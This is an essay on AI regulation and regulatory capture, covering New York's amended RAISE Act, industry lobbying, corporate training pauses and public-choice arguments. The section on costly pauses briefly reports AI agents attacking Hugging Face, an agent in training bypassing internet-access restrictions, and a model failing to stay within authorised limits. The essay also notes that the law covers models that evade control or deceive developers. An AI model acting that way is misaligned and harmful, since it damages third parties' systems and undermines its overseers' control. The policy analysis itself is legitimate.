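The loss of the deployment ban probably matters more than the smaller penalties. A fine of $3 million or $30 million would barely affect a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but under the June text the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. The narrower definition of an incident matters too. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, the June text would probably have required a report within 72 hours, while the amended text counts such a theft as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

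Not every change weakened the law. The amended version defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the original required at least 100. It also makes large developers send the new office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. But developers don't have to do any of this until January 2027, whereas the June version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law.

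Hochul said that building on California's framework created "a unified benchmark" for leading technology states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had argued in material published by the New York State Senate that the original bill was already targeted and wouldn't stifle innovation. One of its backers told IAPP, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that it held companies to "even less than what they promised".

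Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the state, welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce conflicting rules. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul tried to soften the liability companies could face when they report incidents. A super PAC funded by AI investors began campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, a month before Hochul signed it.

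The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is the easiest to attempt. A critic could say the public interest requires that a state can block the release of a model likely to kill many people, and that it learns of near misses. Hochul could reply that nobody knows what an "unreasonable risk" is, and that a vague ban would produce lawsuits without making anyone safer. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of enacted statutes as one measure of the public interest. That measure works well when an agency ignores its statute, but New York's legislature voted for both versions of this law. The critic's account is still clear enough to pass the first part of the test, though many reasonable people would reject it.

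The evidence for the second part is strong. Apart from the new office and its reports, most of the important changes reduced developers' obligations or the consequences of not meeting them. Anyone who accepts the critic's account of the public interest should accept that the law moved away from it.

The case falls short on the third part. The super PAC's campaign put pressure on Bores, not directly on Hochul, and Tech:NYC's statement came after the deal, so it doesn't show what the group had asked for. It is also unclear whether lobbying caused the change. Hochul may have wanted one standard for its own sake, or thought that a law resembling California's would be safer from attack after President Trump on 11 December ordered lawsuits against state AI laws. The most useful missing evidence would be dated drafts and the companies' letters to her office. The accusation would be much stronger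 if the deployment ban disappeared from a draft days after a developer had objected to it, and much weaker if Hochul had decided to remove it before any company complained.

The legislators' partial success also counts against the idea that industry dictated the result. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the bill would have died if Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, which gave her considerable bargaining power. Still, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says she reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty and settled for a $3 million maximum on later violations. California's law also became milder after industry objected to an earlier bill, but Illinois then added compulsory audits, so the states show no consistent pattern. The New York revision may be a case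 of weak corrosive capture, but that hasn't been established.

### Pauses that cost money

Companies sometimes do things that seem to hurt their profits. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

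Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The state safety laws can't explain much of this, because a $1 million penalty is tiny next to the cost of delaying a major model. But self-interest might still explain it, since companies whose agents break into other people's computers can face lawsuits and lose customers. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that developers have strong incentives to avoid failures that would hurt their reputations and bring harsher regulation, although they think developers' genuine concern plays a part too.

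Suppose a pause costs a company $300 million in delayed sales, and another serious incident would cost it $5 billion. If the pause makes an incident 10 percentage points less likely, it saves the company an expected $500 million, so self-interest is enough to explain it. If it makes an incident only 4 points less likely, it saves an expected $200 million, and the company has given up $100 million to protect other people. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the company believed about the risk.

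A company might also pause in the hope that the law will eventually make its competitors do the same. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in the same month as its broader pause, and such rules would have stopped rivals from taking advantage of the delay. The pause may have made that request more credible. But the pause cost money immediately, while the law was only a possibility, so pausing to help bring about the law would have been a risky way to make a profit.

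Some of OpenAI's other conduct looks less careful. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be partly responsible. A company that cared only about its reputation would be more careful about things the public can see than about things the public can't. An announced pause and an unreported incident fit that pattern, but two events are weak evidence.

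Employees' conduct is harder to explain by profit. OpenAI's staff protested when the company's president funded a campaign for light regulation, and he withdrew a second donation. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares, and stricter rules would reduce their value by 5 percent. She would lose $100,000 if the campaign failed, so narrow self-interest gives her no reason to object to it. If she objects anyway, she may want her colleagues' respect or worry about the company's public image, but it is at least as plausible that she thinks the campaign is wrong.

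The clearest example on the other side is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what a cynic would have predicted. The promise was easy to keep while dangerous models were far away, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition made keeping it harder.

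### When belief and interest agree

Anthropic could defend the change by saying that if it stops while less careful companies continue, those companies will have the most capable models. That may be true, and Anthropic's staff may sincerely believe it, but the belief is also convenient because Anthropic makes money by continuing.

People can sincerely hold views that serve their interests. People who think powerful AI is dangerous but that careful developers should build it will tend to join Anthropic, while people who think the danger is exaggerated will tend to work elsewhere. Investors give more money to founders whose beliefs lead to profitable products. And people find it easier to accept an argument when their salary depends on it. An executive can therefore be honest about her reasons and still hold a view that wouldn't have survived in her company if it had been unprofitable.

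Most public statements are weak evidence of a company's motives. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety for its own sake or only about profit. If a company that cares about safety would pause 90 percent of the time after an incident and a profit-seeking one 60 percent of the time, a pause should raise the observer's confidence that the company cares from 50 to 60 percent. If a profit-seeking company would pause only 10 percent of the time, a pause should raise that confidence to 90 percent. The size of the sacrifice matters less than how unlikely a profit-seeking company would be to make it.

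Better evidence would come from cases where belief and self-interest would lead to different behaviour. For example, a limit on the size of new models protects a company that already has the best one. If a company supports such a limit when it is ahead and still supports it after falling behind, safety is a better explanation than profit. Statements made before the company had anything to sell would also help, as would internal records of managers accepting a loss they expected nobody outside to notice.

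### Capture as an accusation

Companies that oppose a rule can gain by accusing its supporters of capture. Complaining that a bill would cost them money persuades few voters, but claiming that it was written for their largest competitors makes them sound like defenders of the public. Andreessen Horowitz used that kind of argument against SB 1047, although the largest competitors were also trying to stop the bill. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere when they serve the accuser's interests, and list the firm among their examples.

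Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups whether industry had captured 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave all the groups the same definition of capture, but groups involved in the same decision still disagreed. Those that hadn't got what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured.

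The finding means that an accusation of capture from a losing group is weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't prove the group wrong. If industry had captured a decision, the losers would have good reason to say so and the winners would have good reason to deny it. This applies to safety campaigners as much as to companies. A campaigner who wanted New York's deployment ban and an investor who wanted no law could both describe the RAISE Act as captured, and both accusations would need to pass the same test.

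People who call a rule captured often recommend abolishing it. Carpenter and Moss describe a 2002 article co-written by the economist Simeon Djankov, which found that strict rules on starting a business mainly benefited politicians and officials. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that encouraged countries to remove such rules. The article may have been right about many of these rules, but a weakly captured rule can still be better than no rule.

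### Tabarrok's case against government

In his 2024 essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes the stronger argument that governments' own incentives would make AI regulation dangerous even without capture by companies. Most of the damage from a global catastrophe would fall on other countries or come after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to compete militarily with other governments and to protect well-organised groups at home. He therefore expects regulation to slow useful civilian AI while governments go on building the most dangerous kinds. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments held back civilian power stations while building thousands of bombs.

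New York's law partly supports this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so it wouldn't cover a lawful military system, however dangerous. An innocent explanation is that a state has little power to regulate the federal government, but a Pentagon official still has less to fear from the law than an OpenAI executive does.

In the essay, Tabarrok predicted that no government would seriously consider rules against AI systems acting on their own against human interests. New York's amended law covers models that evade their developer's control, and it requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them. He was wrong about what governments would discuss, but he may still be right about how far they would go, because these provisions require developers to disclose such behavior, not prevent it.

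The best reply to Tabarrok is to apply the same scrutiny to companies. In the earlier example, a release had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm worldwide, which is $5 billion in expected harm. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the harm fell evenly, a government that cared only about Americans would count $200 million of it. If its politicians also ignored the four-fifths of that harm that would come after they left office, they would count $40 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets would count $10 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. Tabarrok is right that the government would ignore nearly all of the harm, but the developer would ignore more. A selfish government would therefore stop a release that a selfish developer would go ahead with to earn $30 million.

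Regulation isn't necessarily an improvement. The same government would approve a release worth $1 billion, just as the developer would, and might also burden harmless products. If governments would build dangerous military systems with or without civilian safety rules, those systems aren't a cost of the rules unless the rules give the military more control over research or make civilian developers less able to find safety problems first.

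*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that policymakers have been removing safeguards since 2022 because they fear that a rival power will dominate AI. Tabarrok starts from a similar observation, though Abiri wasn't replying to him. Abiri concludes that countries need stronger regulation, while Tabarrok concludes that people should be wary of asking governments for it. Abiri has to explain why governments that removed safeguards out of fear would now adopt stronger ones. Winter and Bullock more cautiously suggest that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the staff and expertise to regulate well later. This would cost less if the danger turned out to be small, but a disaster might come before governments were ready.

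### Comparing real institutions

Many of these arguments rest on a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz criticised in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He called it the nirvana approach, judging a real institution a failure by comparing it with an ideal one. A passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) recommends choosing among "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead.

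Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three errors. People assume that if a market works badly, the government must do better. They treat a benefit as free when somebody would have to pay for it. They also blame an institution for a problem that would disappear only if people were more honest or careful than they are. The mistake is easy to make. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz had made it himself two years earlier, in an article on property rights where he claimed to compare institutions but examined only one.

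Public choice arose partly to correct this error in other economists' work, and Tabarrok uses it that way when he says that dangerous companies aren't a sufficient reason to involve the government. But an economist who lists the ways a regulator can fail and then recommends leaving developers alone has made the opposite error. The alternative to New York's flawed law was to rely on safety promises that companies had written themselves and could change, as Anthropic did in February.

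The Pigovian approach has the opposite weakness, since it tends to compare real companies with an ideal regulator. The regulator in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues is never overconfident and never wants a job in the industry. A fair comparison would use a tax that years of lobbying had left far too low, with exemptions for the companies that lobbied most effectively. No government has tried a Pigovian tax on AI risk, so there is no real example to examine.

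Coase asked for the same kind of comparison as Demsetz, but modern versions of his approach often fall short because they rely on people behaving better than they have reason to. They need homeowners to state their true price and auditors to criticise the companies that pay them. State inspectors can be lenient too, so showing that private auditors are imperfect doesn't settle which is better. Frontier AI has some real Coasian arrangements to study, such as the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host, but they are too new to have much of a record.

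Demsetz's warning also applies to the RAISE Act. Compared with the June text, the amended law is a clear loss for anyone who wanted the state to be able to stop a dangerous release. But Hochul could have let the bill die, so the June text may never have been an option. If the only alternative in December was no law, the legislators who accepted the compromise did well. If lobbying was the reason she wouldn't sign the original, industry had removed the better option before the final bargaining began.
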